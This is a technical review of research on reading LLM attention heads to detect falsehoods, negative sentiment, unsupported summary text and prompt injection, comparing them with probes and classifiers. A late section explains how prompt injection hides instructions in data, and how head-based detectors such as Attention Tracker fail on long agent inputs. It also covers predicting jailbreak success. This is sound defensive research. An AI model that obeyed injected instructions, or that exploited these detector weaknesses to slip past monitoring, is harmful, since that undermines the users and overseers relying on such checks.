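RAUQ is a more relevant test because it selects heads whose attention to the previous token changes when the model makes a mistake. On AVeriTeC it did about as well as INTRA, which Vazhentsev and colleagues developed and trained on labelled claims. But RAUQ also uses token probabilities, which seem to account for nearly all of its performance in this model. On all nine datasets, its AUROC was within about 0.01 of the AUROC for mean token entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about each next token without using attention.

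These results show that a signal found in a few heads by looking at a small number of answers may add little when researchers test it on real claims. They do not show that filter heads would fail on the same claims, because none of the attention-based methods involves asking the model which statements are false and then recording where its heads attend.

### Claims outside the model's knowledge

The most basic objection to using heads as fact-checkers is that they cannot flag an error the model lacks the information to recognize. The table supports this objection, since INTRA and the written verdict both separate true from false almost perfectly for facts about cities but do much worse on real claims. INTRA's training on a different kind of claim may explain part of its drop, but it can't explain the drop in the written verdict, which needs no training. Web search raised the written verdict's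 score from 0.629 to 0.744 on AVeriTeC, which suggests that missing information was a large part of the problem. The gain on X-Fact is harder to interpret, because models often refused to judge claims in languages other than English.

*ClaimCheck* (2025) reports a similar gap. Without any evidence, GPT-4o judged 53.2 percent of AVeriTeC claims correctly, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B judged 52.0 percent. The ClaimCheck system, which uses Qwen3-4B and searches the web, reached 76.4 percent. (Coin-tossing is not the right comparison here, because AVeriTeC has other possible verdicts besides "supported" and "refuted".)

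Larger and newer models know more than the ones in these studies, so their heads may have more knowledge to draw on. This helps with errors in established facts, such as who wrote a famous book, but not with errors about events after a model's training. A user can put the missing evidence in the prompt, but the task then becomes finding statements that the evidence does not support rather than statements that are false, and this requires a different test.

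### Negated sentences

A second objection is that a direction that separates true from false in one kind of sentence may not do so in another. Most of the evidence comes from trained probes, but it bears on heads too. If we ignore the model's position encoding, the query-key score for a sentence is

score = q · (hW_K) = h · (qW_Kᵀ)

where h is the vector at the end of the sentence and W_K is the matrix that turns it into a key state. Once the question has fixed q, the head scores h just as a linear probe would, applying the same direction to every sentence in the passage.

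Several researchers had found that probes trained on affirmative sentences failed on sentences with "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained this in *Truth is Universal* (2024) with two directions in the model's activations. One separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated. The other separates them in affirmative sentences but gives the opposite result in negated ones.

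Suppose the first entry of a vector measures the general direction and the second measures the direction that depends on wording. In an early layer, a true affirmative sentence has the vector (1, 2) and a false one has (−1, −2). A probe trained on these sentences learns the direction (1, 2), which gives them scores of 5 and −5. Negation changes the sign of the second entry, so a true negated sentence has the vector (1, −2) and scores 1 − 4 = −3, while a false one scores 3. The probe therefore gets every affirmative sentence right and every negated one wrong.

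This is close to what Poulis and colleagues observed. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on other affirmative statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, the direction that depends on wording explained about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10 percent. By layer 12 each explained about a third, and in the middle layers the general direction became dominant. If the toy vectors are instead (2, 1) for a true affirmative sentence and (2, −1) for a true negated one, the probe becomes (2, 1) and scores them 5 and 3, both on the correct side.

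The problem may therefore be less serious for filter heads, which are mostly in the middle layers. But a head could still fail by using the wrong direction even where a better one exists. Sen Sharma and colleagues' plots for negated descriptions do not show whether this happens, because the negation is in the question, not the text. A proper test would include passages with sentences such as "Christopher Nolan did not direct *E.T.*", which is true, and "Steven Spielberg did not direct *E.T.*", which is false.

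Changes other than negation can also make a probe fail. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that Llama-2-7B represented truth differently in different subject areas, and *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task often failed on another. Poulis and colleagues found the same problem with counting. A probe trained on statements about two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on statements about five, while a probe trained on statements about five reached 0.82.

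In the same study, probes transferred to some extent between very different tasks. A probe trained on simple arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on facts about cities, and close to 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to judge the statement. A group of filter heads may also work better than a single probe, because each head has its own key matrix and so its own direction. It is unknown whether 79 heads cover enough kinds of falsehood for an ordinary article.

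### False alarms on fiction and code

A lie detector for Mistral-7B found most falsehoods but also flagged harmless text, which made it useless. Its developer trained a linear probe on the model's internal vectors, using pairs of true and false statements, and then used it to look for lies in text that the model wrote.

The detector worked well when the model was asked for both facts and lies about the same subjects. On a scale where 1 means honest, about three quarters of the lies scored below 0.1, and about three quarters of the facts scored above 0.8. The detector also gave low scores when the model invented answers to impossible questions, such as one about the ingredients of a potion that doesn't exist.

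But the detector also gave low scores to fiction, computer code and simple reasoning, even when the model's answers were correct. It was more likely to flag the answer "No" than "Yes". Small changes in wording affected the result. For example, it flagged a subtraction problem about an invented currency but not the same problem about dollars. The developer suggested that the probe was detecting whether the model was doing something other than recalling a fact, which it does when lying but also in much ordinary writing.

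Adding fiction to the training data as examples that should not trigger the detector fixed the problem for fiction but not for reasoning. A developer might therefore have to add examples of every kind of text that causes false alarms.

Filter heads might be more specific, since the user asks which statements are false and the heads need no training on a narrow set of lies. But Sen Sharma and colleagues' two passages contain only plain factual claims, so they don't test this. Sentences that mention a falsehood without asserting it could be especially difficult. The Mistral detector gave low scores to the model's descriptions of common misconceptions, even when the model was explaining that they were wrong. A head that behaved the same way would flag many sentences in a fact-checking article.

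## Can heads pick out positive or negative sentiment?

Sentiment should be easier to detect than falsehood, because the words of a review usually show whether the reviewer liked something. A model can classify "The battery life is disappointing" as a complaint without outside knowledge of the keyboard being reviewed. But people often praise and complain in the same sentence, or say the opposite of what they mean, which makes sentiment harder to detect.

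### The *Jaws* and keyboard reviews

Sen Sharma and colleagues tried the same 79 filter heads on two short reviews that mix praise and complaint. They followed the procedure they used for the passages about Carl Sagan and *E.T.*, but had the model look for negative sentences instead of false ones. They report that the approach also works on reviews, but give no accuracy figure.

Two of the six sentences in the *Jaws* review are complaints, one that the film is boring and the other that the characters lack depth and are poorly acted. In the five-sentence keyboard review, the reviewer first says when they bought the keyboard, then praises the keys and the build quality, complains about the battery, and concludes that the keyboard is decent but has some drawbacks.

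A program that searched for "boring", "poorly" and "disappointing" would flag all three clear complaints and none of the praise, so the examples can't separate heads that recognise a negative opinion from heads that respond to negative words. The first sentence about *Jaws* also mentions a shark terrorizing a town, which is unpleasant but not a criticism of the film. Changing "boring" to "gripping" would turn the sentence into praise without removing the shark, so a head that responds to negative opinions should then stop attending to the sentence.

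The last sentence about the keyboard has no obvious correct label, because it contains a complaint but a reader could fairly call it positive overall. A researcher would have to decide whether to count such a sentence as negative before measuring accuracy.

### Sentiment as a direction

A head can match negative sentences only if something in their vectors distinguishes them from positive ones. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that a single direction in the residual stream accounts for much of this difference, with positive text towards one end and negative text towards the other. They studied GPT-2 small and several models from EleutherAI's Pythia family.

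To find the direction, they filled in the template "I thought this movie was ..., I ... it" with either two positive words or two negative ones, then compared the vectors at the adjectives. The simplest of their five methods takes the difference between the average positive and average negative vectors, as SAMD can for its concept vector. The five methods gave similar directions. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between any two was between 0.73 and 0.99, compared with about 0.02 or less for a random direction.

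The template used only a few dozen adjectives, but the direction also picked out sentiment in ordinary web text. Tigges and colleagues took the tokens with the top and bottom 0.1 percent of values and had GPT-4 judge whether they were positive or negative. Its judgments matched the expected sentiment for 78 to 89 percent of the tokens, depending on the method. Like Vig and Belinkov's rankings, this measures precision among the strongest cases but not recall. Most tokens with middling values were neutral.

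They also tested whether the model uses the direction. They paired positive and negative phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews labeled by human readers. In a single layer of Pythia-1.4B, they replaced one phrase's value along the direction with the other's and left the rest of the vector unchanged. The best direction, which came from a method that trains directly on changing the model's answer, reversed that answer in 53.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent for a random direction. Directions from the four simpler methods reversed only 12 to 17 percent of answers, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the method used to find the direction.

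The replacement worked best near the middle of the model. Llama-70B's filter heads are also mostly in the middle layers, so they should be well placed to read sentiment if larger models store it similarly.

### How sentiment reaches the end of a sentence

In the sentence about the shark, "boring" is the fourth word, but a filter head would attend to the last token. This can work only if the model has already carried the sentiment there. Tigges and colleagues found that models carry sentiment forward and store it at commas, full stops and some nouns that have no sentiment of their own. They call this the "summarization motif".

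In GPT-2 small, nine attention heads are mostly responsible for completing a template that ends with "Conclusion: This movie is". Some of these heads read the sentiment directly from the template's adjective and verb. Others copy the sentiment to the word "movie" in the conclusion, and later heads read it from there.

Pythia-2.8B relied more on sentiment stored at punctuation when it processed stories about two people. In one story, John hates parties, Mark loves them, and the text ends with "John feels very", so the model has to predict a word such as "nervous" or "excited". The most important heads attended mainly to the comma after the phrase about John's dislike of parties, and less to the words in the phrase itself.

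Attention to a comma could be meaningless, since punctuation attracts attention anyway. The researchers therefore kept the attention weights fixed and changed what the heads copied. When they reversed the sentiment stored at the commas, the model's preference for the right word fell by 37 percent. Reversing the sentiment stored at the phrases before the commas had about the same effect, a drop of 38 percent, and reversing both lowered the preference by 75 percent.

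Information stored at punctuation also became more important with distance. When the final question came soon after the descriptions of the two people, changing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrases before them. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each description, the ratio rose to 1.15. A filter head reads from the end of the prompt, often from much further away, so it may depend even more on this stored information.

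The largest test used reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Tigges and colleagues kept only reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 percent. They then removed sentiment information from the model's vectors. The last column of the table shows how much less strongly the model then favoured the right label over the wrong one.

| Change to the model's vectors | Accuracy | Share of above-chance accuracy lost | Fall in preference for the right label |
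|---|---|---|---|
| Remove random directions at every token | Over 99% | Under 2% | Under 1% |
| Remove the sentiment direction at every token | 62% | 76% | 71% |
| Remove the sentiment direction at commas only | 82% | 36% | 18% |
| Replace each comma's whole vector with an average one | 81% | 38% | 17% |

Guessing between two labels gives 50 percent accuracy, so the model started 50 points above chance. Removing the direction everywhere lowered its accuracy by 38 points, or 76 percent of that margin. Removing it at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36 percent of the margin. The paper's abstract correctly describes the second loss as "nearly half" of the first, since 18 is 47 percent of 38.

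Commas look less important by the other measure. Removing the sentiment direction at commas reduced the model's preference for the right label by 18 percent, about a quarter of the 71 percent reduction from removing it everywhere. That is still a lot for a punctuation mark, especially since the researchers didn't specifically choose reviews in which the comma came at the end of an opinion. Replacing the commas' entire vectors did hardly more damage than removing this one direction, so nearly everything useful at a comma for this task seems to lie along that direction.

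These results support examining attention at the ends of sentences. A head may have detected a complaint even if the plot highlights the full stop and leaves "boring" unshaded. An analyst who removes punctuation to tidy the plot could discard that evidence.

The same results suggest two ways a detector could fail. If the model stores information about a complaint at a comma in the middle of a sentence, a score that uses only the last token may miss it. And if the model carries an opinion forward to a noun in the next sentence, as GPT-2 carried it to "movie", a detector that relies on a head attending to that noun would flag the wrong sentence. Tigges and colleagues did not study filter heads or ask their models to pick out sentences, so the frequency of either error is unknown.

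### How accurately probes read sentiment

Trained probes give a better idea of how much information about sentiment is available at the end of a text. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) trained probes on three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The largest, Llama-3.1-8B, is one of the models with filter heads. The researchers used three sets of film reviews, each with about 7,000 to 8,500 labelled reviews for training and a separate test set.

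Among probes trained on the residual stream at the last token, the best types were right about 90 percent of the time in the middle layers of all three models. Two of those types were linear. As in GPT-2 and Pythia, the last token in these newer models usually contains enough information by the middle layers to tell praise from complaint.

But when Di Palma and colleagues compared the last token with five ways of combining all the tokens, such as averaging them, no single choice was best in every case. They point out that a text like "My name is XYZ and I'm happy" ends on the emotional word, while "I'm happy because my name is XYZ" has it near the start. A filter head that attends to the last token of a sentence has to rely on whatever the model stored there, while a probe that averages the tokens can still use the earlier word.

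The probes generally beat prompting the same models to classify sentiment, by up to 14 percent. The comparison included prompts with and without worked examples, and prompts that told the model to reason first. It did not include larger models, which may answer such questions better. A probe can also save memory if the user only wants to detect sentiment. Di Palma and colleagues kept only the layers up to the most informative one and added a small classifier, which reduced memory use by 57 percent on average. Filter heads have no comparable accuracy figure.

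Di Palma and colleagues measured this accuracy on the residual stream, not on individual heads. They chose the residual stream over alternatives such as head outputs because it was marginally more accurate in early tests. The small difference suggests that heads carry much of the same information, but it is not evidence that they attend to the right sentences.

Researchers could test filter heads directly on existing data by combining several one-sentence reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank into a passage, asking the model which sentences are negative, and comparing the heads' attention with the dataset's labels. Some passages should contain no negative reviews, to test whether the heads detect if any are present as well as where they are.

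### Heads that affect the sentiment of written text

Other studies have found heads that affect whether a model writes positive or negative text. Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026), in *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, asked how a model reverses the sentiment of a text while changing as little else as possible. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is" and measured how much each head favoured a suitable word, such as "bad", over the original "good". They used three kinds of prompt and 200 pairs of words, half changing from positive to negative and half from negative to positive.

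In the example, two heads attend to the same word but have opposite effects. From the last token, head 1 in layer 10 puts 0.54 of its attention on "good" and makes the model more likely to repeat it. Head 7 in layer 9 puts 0.30 on "good" and helps the model switch to "bad". A third head, head 5 in layer 7, puts 0.57 on the label "Negative" and also helps the model switch. A reader could not tell from the attention of the first two heads alone which one preserves the original sentiment.

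The first head probably does not preserve sentiment at all. Nguyen and colleagues also used prompts ending in "This movie is not", where repeating "good" gives the correct, negative sentence. The effects of the important heads mostly reversed, and the head that had worked against the right answer now supported it. It still favoured "good" even though the meaning of the sentence had changed, as one would expect from a head that copies the earlier adjective.

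The heads affect the output. In a test on film reviews, Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-2 rewrite whole sentences and multiplied what the head in layer 7 copied from the target label. The share of rewrites that a separate classifier placed in the opposite category rose from under 50 to over 90 percent, while the amount of editing changed by less than 10 percent. They found similar patterns in Pythia-410M and Llama-3.2-1B, although attention seemed to contribute more to reversing sentiment in those models.

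Basile and colleagues found sentiment heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that can describe images, with their method of matching head outputs to a list of words. Reversing the outputs of 16 selected heads removed almost all the sentiment words from the model's captions, which kept more than 80 percent of their original score for agreement with human descriptions. Multiplying the outputs of 32 heads by five increased the number of sentiment words by more than 60 percent. In one example with 16 heads, the original caption described a young woman with a smile. Reversing the heads removed the smile from the caption, and amplifying them changed the description to a happy girl with a big smile.

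These heads would be poor candidates for detecting complaints, because the researchers selected them by their output while the model processes an image, not a review. A list that contains both "smile" and "sad", like the one in the paper's illustration, selects heads for emotion in general, and those heads might not distinguish a happy caption from a sad one.

### Negation

Negation is the only difficult case that has been measured directly. Tigges and colleagues studied 27 examples, including "You never fail" and "Don't doubt it", in which a negative word takes on a positive meaning. In the first layers of GPT-2 small, "fail" and "doubt" had negative values along the sentiment direction. By layer 10, the value had become positive in 78 to 100 percent of the examples, depending on the method used to find the direction. With two of the five methods, the new value was typically less than half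 the size of the original, so a detector with a strict threshold could still miss some of these phrases.

In all the examples just quoted, the negation comes before the emotional word. When it comes later, as in "The film was good in no respect", the mask prevents it from affecting the vector at "good". Only the vector at a later token, such as the full stop, can encode that the sentence is a complaint. A filter head that attends to the end of the sentence could handle this case better than one that attends to the adjective, but none of the 27 examples tests this.

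### Sentences with both praise and complaint

Tigges and colleagues' stories about John and Mark show that a model can represent two opposite feelings separately, at least when the feelings belong to different people and each feeling has its own phrase and comma. A sentence such as "It's a decent keyboard but has some drawbacks" is harder, because its full stop may have to represent both opinions. If praise adds 2 along the sentiment direction and a complaint subtracts 2, the total is zero, the same as for a sentence that expresses no opinion.

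A model could avoid this problem by also recording how emotional the text is. Tigges and colleagues mention a second direction that responds to both positive and negative emotional words. Suppose the first entry of a vector measures emotion and the second measures sentiment, so that praise adds (2, 2) and a complaint adds (2, −2). The table shows the scores from two possible queries.

| Sentence | Vector | Score with query (0, −1) | Score with query (1, −1) |
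|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | (2, 2) | −2 | 0 |
| Complaint | (2, −2) | 2 | 4 |
| Both | (4, 0) | 0 | 4 |
| No opinion | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

A head that looks for negative sentences could select only those that are negative on balance, or every sentence that contains a complaint. Both are reasonable readings of "negative", and the wording of the question might determine which one the model uses. Asking "Which sentences contain a complaint?" would be clearer than asking which are negative, though nobody has tested whether filter heads respond to the difference. Another option is to split the text into clauses before scoring it.

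### Sarcasm and other people's opinions

None of the five studies in this section tests sarcasm separately. Film review datasets probably include some sarcastic reviews, but an overall accuracy of 90 percent could hide poor results on such a small group. In "Great, the battery died again", the first word is positive, and the model has to use the later words to detect the reviewer's annoyance. Models probably differ in whether a middle layer has detected it by the end of the sentence, and a larger model may do better than those in these experiments.

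Quoted opinions are also untested. A review might say "My brother called it dull, but I loved every minute". A user looking for unhappy customers would not want this sentence flagged, but someone studying what people say about the product might. The stories about John and Mark are somewhat encouraging, because Pythia-2.8B had to connect each feeling with the right person. But the prompt named that person, and the stories used a fixed template. A fair test would include reviews that quote critics the reviewer disagrees with, and compare a question about negative sentences with one about the reviewer's own complaints.

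## How accurate are head-based detectors beside external classifiers?

Sen Sharma and colleagues ran only one test of how accurately a filter head classifies. It used the names of objects rather than sentences, and compared the head with only one other method, a weak one. Comparisons with trained probes, text classifiers and judge models come from studies of other targets, such as claims that a document does not support or instructions hidden in data.

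### A probe that needs no training

The test used head 19 in layer 35 of Llama-70B, the head with the largest individual effect. For each of 16 classes of object, the researchers wrote prompts that asked for a member of the class and saved the head's query state. To classify an object, they took the vector *h* at the last token of its name, turned it into a key state with the head's own key matrix, and chose the class whose query gave the highest dot product:

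predicted class = argmax over classes of q_class · (W_K h)

The probe always picks the class with the highest score, however poor the match. Suppose the query for "fruit" is (2, 0) and the query for "vehicle" is (0, 2). A peach with key (3, 0) scores 6 for fruit and 0 for vehicle, while a pen with key (0.1, 0) scores 0.2 and 0, so the probe calls both of them fruit. Forcing a choice didn't matter in the test because each of the 238 objects belonged to one of the 16 classes, but a detector for ordinary text would need a threshold.

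Sen Sharma and colleagues plot the accuracy for vectors from each layer and describe it as strong, but they don't state a figure. Guessing would be right about 6 percent of the time if the classes were equally large. The probe has no trained weights, but it relies on some labelled data, because the researchers chose this head using questions about objects from the same dataset.

The rival method replaces each query with the model's output vector for the name of the class, such as "fruit". It measures how strongly the vector at "peach" pushes the model towards writing "fruit" next. "Fruit" is unlikely to come straight after "peach", so this method can fail even when the vector clearly encodes that a peach is a fruit.

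The researchers call their probe "a training-free alternative to traditional linear probing methods", but they did not compare it with a trained linear probe. With only about 15 objects per class, a trained probe might have done poorly, and working well without examples could be the best reason to use a filter head. The test doesn't show how many examples a trained probe would need to match the filter head. The researchers also did not test the simplest option, which is to ask the model what category an object such as a peach belongs to.

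### What a fair comparison would include

A fair test would run every detector on the same texts and score it against the same labels. It would compare head-based detectors with at least four alternatives, because outperforming each one would show something different.

| Rival | What it uses | What it would mean if the heads did better |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own written answer | The same model and question | The heads contain information that the answer leaves out |
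| A linear probe on the residual stream | The model's vectors and labelled examples | Reading particular heads is better than reading a whole layer |
| A fine-tuned text classifier | The text and labelled examples | Access to the model's internals is worth the trouble |
| A prompted judge model | The text and an instruction | Asking another model is not enough |

The researchers would also have to choose the heads, the threshold and the wording of the question on separate data, report how much compute each method uses, and repeat the test on unfamiliar kinds of text. A head-based detector could be less accurate than a fine-tuned classifier on familiar reviews and still be the better choice for a concept that nobody has labelled.

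The labels can also bias the comparison. If a judge model produced them, that judge will get a perfect or nearly perfect score, and every other method can only approach it. Several of the studies below have this problem, and none includes all four rival methods. The study of fact-checking methods by Vazhentsev and colleagues comes closer because it compares attention scores with trained probes and written verdicts, but it didn't test filter heads.

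### Unsupported claims in summaries and answers

A model that summarises an article sometimes adds a detail that the article doesn't contain. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, tried to detect such additions from where the heads attend while the model writes. For each head, they calculated

lookback ratio = A_document / (A_document + A_new)

where A_document is the average weight on a token of the document and A_new is the average weight on a token that the model has already written. If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on a document of 300 tokens and 0.2 on 50 new tokens, the averages are 0.002 and 0.004, so the ratio is 0.33. The researchers averaged each head's ratio over a stretch of text and trained a linear classifier on the ratios of all 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

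Lookback Lens is a trained detector that uses attention to check the text a model is writing, not a passage the model has been given. The paper still provides one of the most informative early tests, because it compares attention with both a probe and external classifiers.

The data came from 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions. GPT-4o marked the unsupported parts, and its judgments agreed with human ones on 97 percent of 70 sampled summaries. The researchers compared Lookback Lens with linear classifiers on whole layers of the same model and with two external classifiers that check whether one text follows from another. They fine-tuned one of the external classifiers, a small model called DeBERTa, on the same data as Lookback Lens. The other had already been trained on about 731,000 labelled examples.

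The table shows each detector's AUROC on a task it was not trained on. Every detector except the ready-made classifier was trained on answers and tested on summaries, or the reverse.

| Detector | Summaries, marked spans | Answers, marked spans | Summaries, short windows | Answers, short windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.853 | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.660 |
| Probe on layer 28 | 0.836 | 0.847 | 0.577 | 0.588 |
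| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.551 | 0.710 | 0.530 | 0.649 |
| Ready-made text classifier | 0.766 | 0.586 | 0.571 | 0.618 |

In the first two columns, the detectors scored stretches of text that GPT-4o had already separated into supported and unsupported ones. Attention and the probe did about equally well, and both beat the external classifiers. In practice, nobody marks these boundaries in advance. When the detectors scored eight-token windows instead, attention did best, but its AUROC of 0.66 is too low for most uses.

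The order changes when the detectors are trained and tested on windows from the same task. The layer-28 probe then reached 0.973 for answers and 0.952 for summaries, while Lookback Lens reached 0.871 and 0.853. The probe had evidently learned details of each task that did not help on the other. Attention ratios contain less of this detail, which may be why the scores of Lookback Lens fell less when it was tested on the other task.

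Chuang and colleagues also used the detectors to improve the model's writing. At each step, the model generated eight continuations, and they kept the one a detector scored best. On a new set of news articles, the share of summaries that GPT-4o judged correct rose from 49.0 percent to 58.6 percent with Lookback Lens, which uses the model's attention, and to 59.0 percent with the ready-made text classifier, which was trained on far more data.

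These external classifiers are small and now old. A current judge model would be a much stronger baseline, but the researchers could not have used GPT-4o because they would have been grading it against its own labels.

There is less evidence about head outputs. Chuang and colleagues tried classifiers on the combined output of all the heads in a layer and found that they performed only slightly differently from classifiers on the residual stream. Chi and colleagues found that essay-grading probes on single heads outperformed an earlier grading system, but they had used the test essays to choose those heads. Neither result gives a strong reason to expect classifiers on head outputs to be more accurate than classifiers on a whole layer.

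### Moving a detector to a new model

Labels collected for one model may be of little use for another. To move Lookback Lens from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 to the 13-billion-parameter one, Chuang and colleagues had to fit a formula that estimated the smaller model's 1,024 ratios from the larger model's 1,600. On marked spans, the transferred detector had an AUROC of 0.735 for summaries and 0.782 for answers, compared with 0.840 and 0.843 for a detector trained on the larger model.

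*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B with Mistral-7B, which also has 32 layers of 32 heads. For a token that both models' detectors should flag, it paired the lookback ratios of heads in the same position, such as head 13 of layer 30. The correlation was only 0.04, so a classifier that has learned to use a certain head in one model has learned almost nothing about the head in the same position in another.

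LEMON is a trained network designed to avoid this problem. It treats tokens as points and attention weights as links between them, and reordering the heads within a layer doesn't change its score. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on five models and tested it on a sixth, using each of the six as the test model in turn. The task was again to detect unsupported text in summaries, answers and descriptions of data.

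| Detector | Mean AUROC on an unseen model |
|---|---|
| LEMON | 0.694 |
| Token probabilities | 0.598 |
| Lookback Lens, after matching up the heads | 0.571 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.515 |
| Probe on layer 24 | 0.514 |

The score of 0.515 shows that Lookback Lens needs new labels for each new model, but it is weak evidence of how well the method works within a single model. The probe also needs new labels for each model. It could not be expected to transfer, because the entries of a vector have no shared meaning across models.

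LEMON also uses token probabilities, so its lead might not come from attention. Without them, its AUROC was 0.656, still higher than that of token probabilities alone. RAUQ's accuracy on real claims, by contrast, came almost entirely from token probabilities. LEMON also outperformed token probabilities when ten other models answered general-knowledge questions without a document, averaging 0.677 compared with 0.538.

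Bar-Shalom and colleagues left judge models out of the main comparison because running a second model takes too much computation for continuous monitoring, whereas LEMON added only 6 to 8 percent to the time needed to generate each token. That is reasonable if speed matters most, but a user who cares more about accuracy needs the comparison with a judge, which could score well above LEMON's AUROC of 0.69. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model also produced some of the labels, so some of LEMON's apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

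### Instructions hidden in data

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in text that a model is supposed to treat as data, such as an email it has to summarise. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) tries to detect these attacks by measuring how much attention selected heads give to the user's original instruction. If these heads' average attention to it falls below a threshold, the detector flags the text.

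The researchers chose the heads using 30 harmless sentences written by GPT-4 and the same sentences with a crude attack added. They kept a head only if its average attention to the instruction on harmless text, minus four standard deviations, was higher than its average on attacks, plus four standard deviations. For example, a head that averages 0.60 on harmless text (standard deviation 0.03) and 0.20 on attacks (standard deviation 0.05) would pass, because 0.48 is higher than 0.40.

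Hung and colleagues tested their head-based detector on two public collections of attacks, using five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They compared it with methods that included two fine-tuned DeBERTa classifiers, one from the security company Protect AI and one from Meta, and methods that prompt a language model. They report an AUROC up to 10 percent higher than any of these, though that figure comes from the most favourable comparison, not the average. The result is still among the most encouraging early ones, because a few heads chosen with 30 artificial sentences competed with classifiers trained on large collections of attacks.

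The advantage did not hold on a harder test. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tried Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model acts as an assistant and encounters attacks inside bank records or chat messages. Detection was close to chance for most model families, which they attribute to the long, structured data that such assistants read.

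Length alone could cause a detector to flag harmless text. In the original software, a head's score is its attention to the instruction divided by its attention to the instruction and data together. Suppose a head gives 0.30 of its attention to the instruction and 0.0005 to each token of harmless data. With 100 tokens of data, the score is 0.30 / 0.35, or 0.86. With 1,000 tokens, it is 0.30 / 0.80, or 0.38, so a threshold set on short texts would flag the longer text even though it contains no attack.

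Kawasaki and Lee then replaced the plain average with a trained classifier that uses every head. It gives more weight to heads whose attention shifts strongly during attacks and less to heads whose attention varies a lot anyway. This improved detection on benchmarks with assistants and tools, but a classifier trained on other data still transferred poorly to AgentDojo. Versions that also accounted for correlations between heads did worse, falling to chance on unfamiliar data. The researchers conclude that the approach works better with labelled examples from where it will be used, which removes much of its original appeal.

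Their results are somewhat imprecise because the AgentDojo data had only 51 samples and another benchmark had 992 attacks but only 16 harmless cases. They also fixed an error in the original software that had misplaced the boundary between instruction and data for some models, so the earlier scores may be inexact too.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested a similar idea on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model give a harmful answer. They tried to predict from the prompt alone whether the attack would succeed. A simple rule based on attention to the instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.585 across six models, while LEMON reached 0.650. Every harmful request ended in the same string of characters, so the test doesn't show how well either method would predict the success of other attacks.

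### Passages that answer a question

Heads have done best at finding relevant documents, which resembles what filter heads do with lists. In *Expert Heads*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with ten documents, two of which contained the evidence needed to answer. They looked for heads that attended more to each of the two than to any other document, wherever the two appeared in the prompt. They used 5,000 questions from the HotpotQA dataset, each with nine arrangements of the documents.

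For each model, five heads then voted on the ranking. The table shows the percentage of the top two places that went to the right documents. Picking at random would give 20%. The heads' scores come from their attention while the model was writing its answer.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | 57.5 | 52.8 | 49.3 |
| BGE, the best retrieval model tested | 75.2 | 77.1 | 70.3 |
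| Llama-3-8B, five heads | 90.7 | 77.3 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, written ranking | 66.3 | 76.5 | 69.6 |
| Mistral-7B, five heads | 88.9 | 73.3 | 80.5 |
| Mistral-7B, written ranking | 36.5 | 45.1 | 39.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, five heads | 88.5 | 77.9 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, written ranking | 77.8 | 76.6 | 76.7 |

On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the heads far outperform both the retrieval models and the models' own written rankings. The MuSiQue result is more impressive because Wu and colleagues chose the heads on HotpotQA. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, however, Llama's heads lead BGE by only 0.2 points and Mistral's heads trail it. The 2WikiMultiHopQA figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that their heads substantially beat every retrieval model on all three datasets.

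They also report a measure that gives more credit for putting a correct document first, and the heads lead BGE on it by a wide margin everywhere. But BGE's scores on this measure are lower than the usual definition should allow, given its scores in the table, so the two sets of scores may have been calculated differently.

The choice of token affects accuracy here too. When the researchers read attention from the question instead of the written answer, Llama's score fell by 1 to 4 points, and on 2WikiMultiHopQA the heads of all three models fell behind BGE. A user who wants a verdict before the model answers would get these lower scores.

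This is the clearest case of heads beating the same model's written answer, but the written answers were a weak baseline. The models were small, they had at most 30 tokens for the ranking, and Mistral's rankings were not far above chance. Larger current models would probably rank ten documents much better. There are also always exactly two right documents, so the task doesn't penalize a method that can never report "none of these".

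### Probes on whole layers

A developer who can collect labelled examples can train a probe instead of finding special heads. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for the abstract concepts of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. Each probe uses the activations of a whole layer at a single token.

The researchers made the training texts in pairs. GPT-4o took the structure of a sentence from an old book and wrote two new versions, one with the concept and one without. For ambition, one version has a man announcing that he aims to reach a million followers, and the other has a woman posting that her followers need to see something. GPT-4o then labeled each text again using a second prompt, and the researchers kept only pairs in which the two texts received different labels. This left about 8,000 to 15,000 texts per concept.

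Probes for ambition were right 89 to 92 percent of the time at layer 15 and at the last layer in Llama-3-8B and two smaller models. A Llama probe with 80 learned weights instead of 4,096 was still right 88 percent of the time at the last layer.

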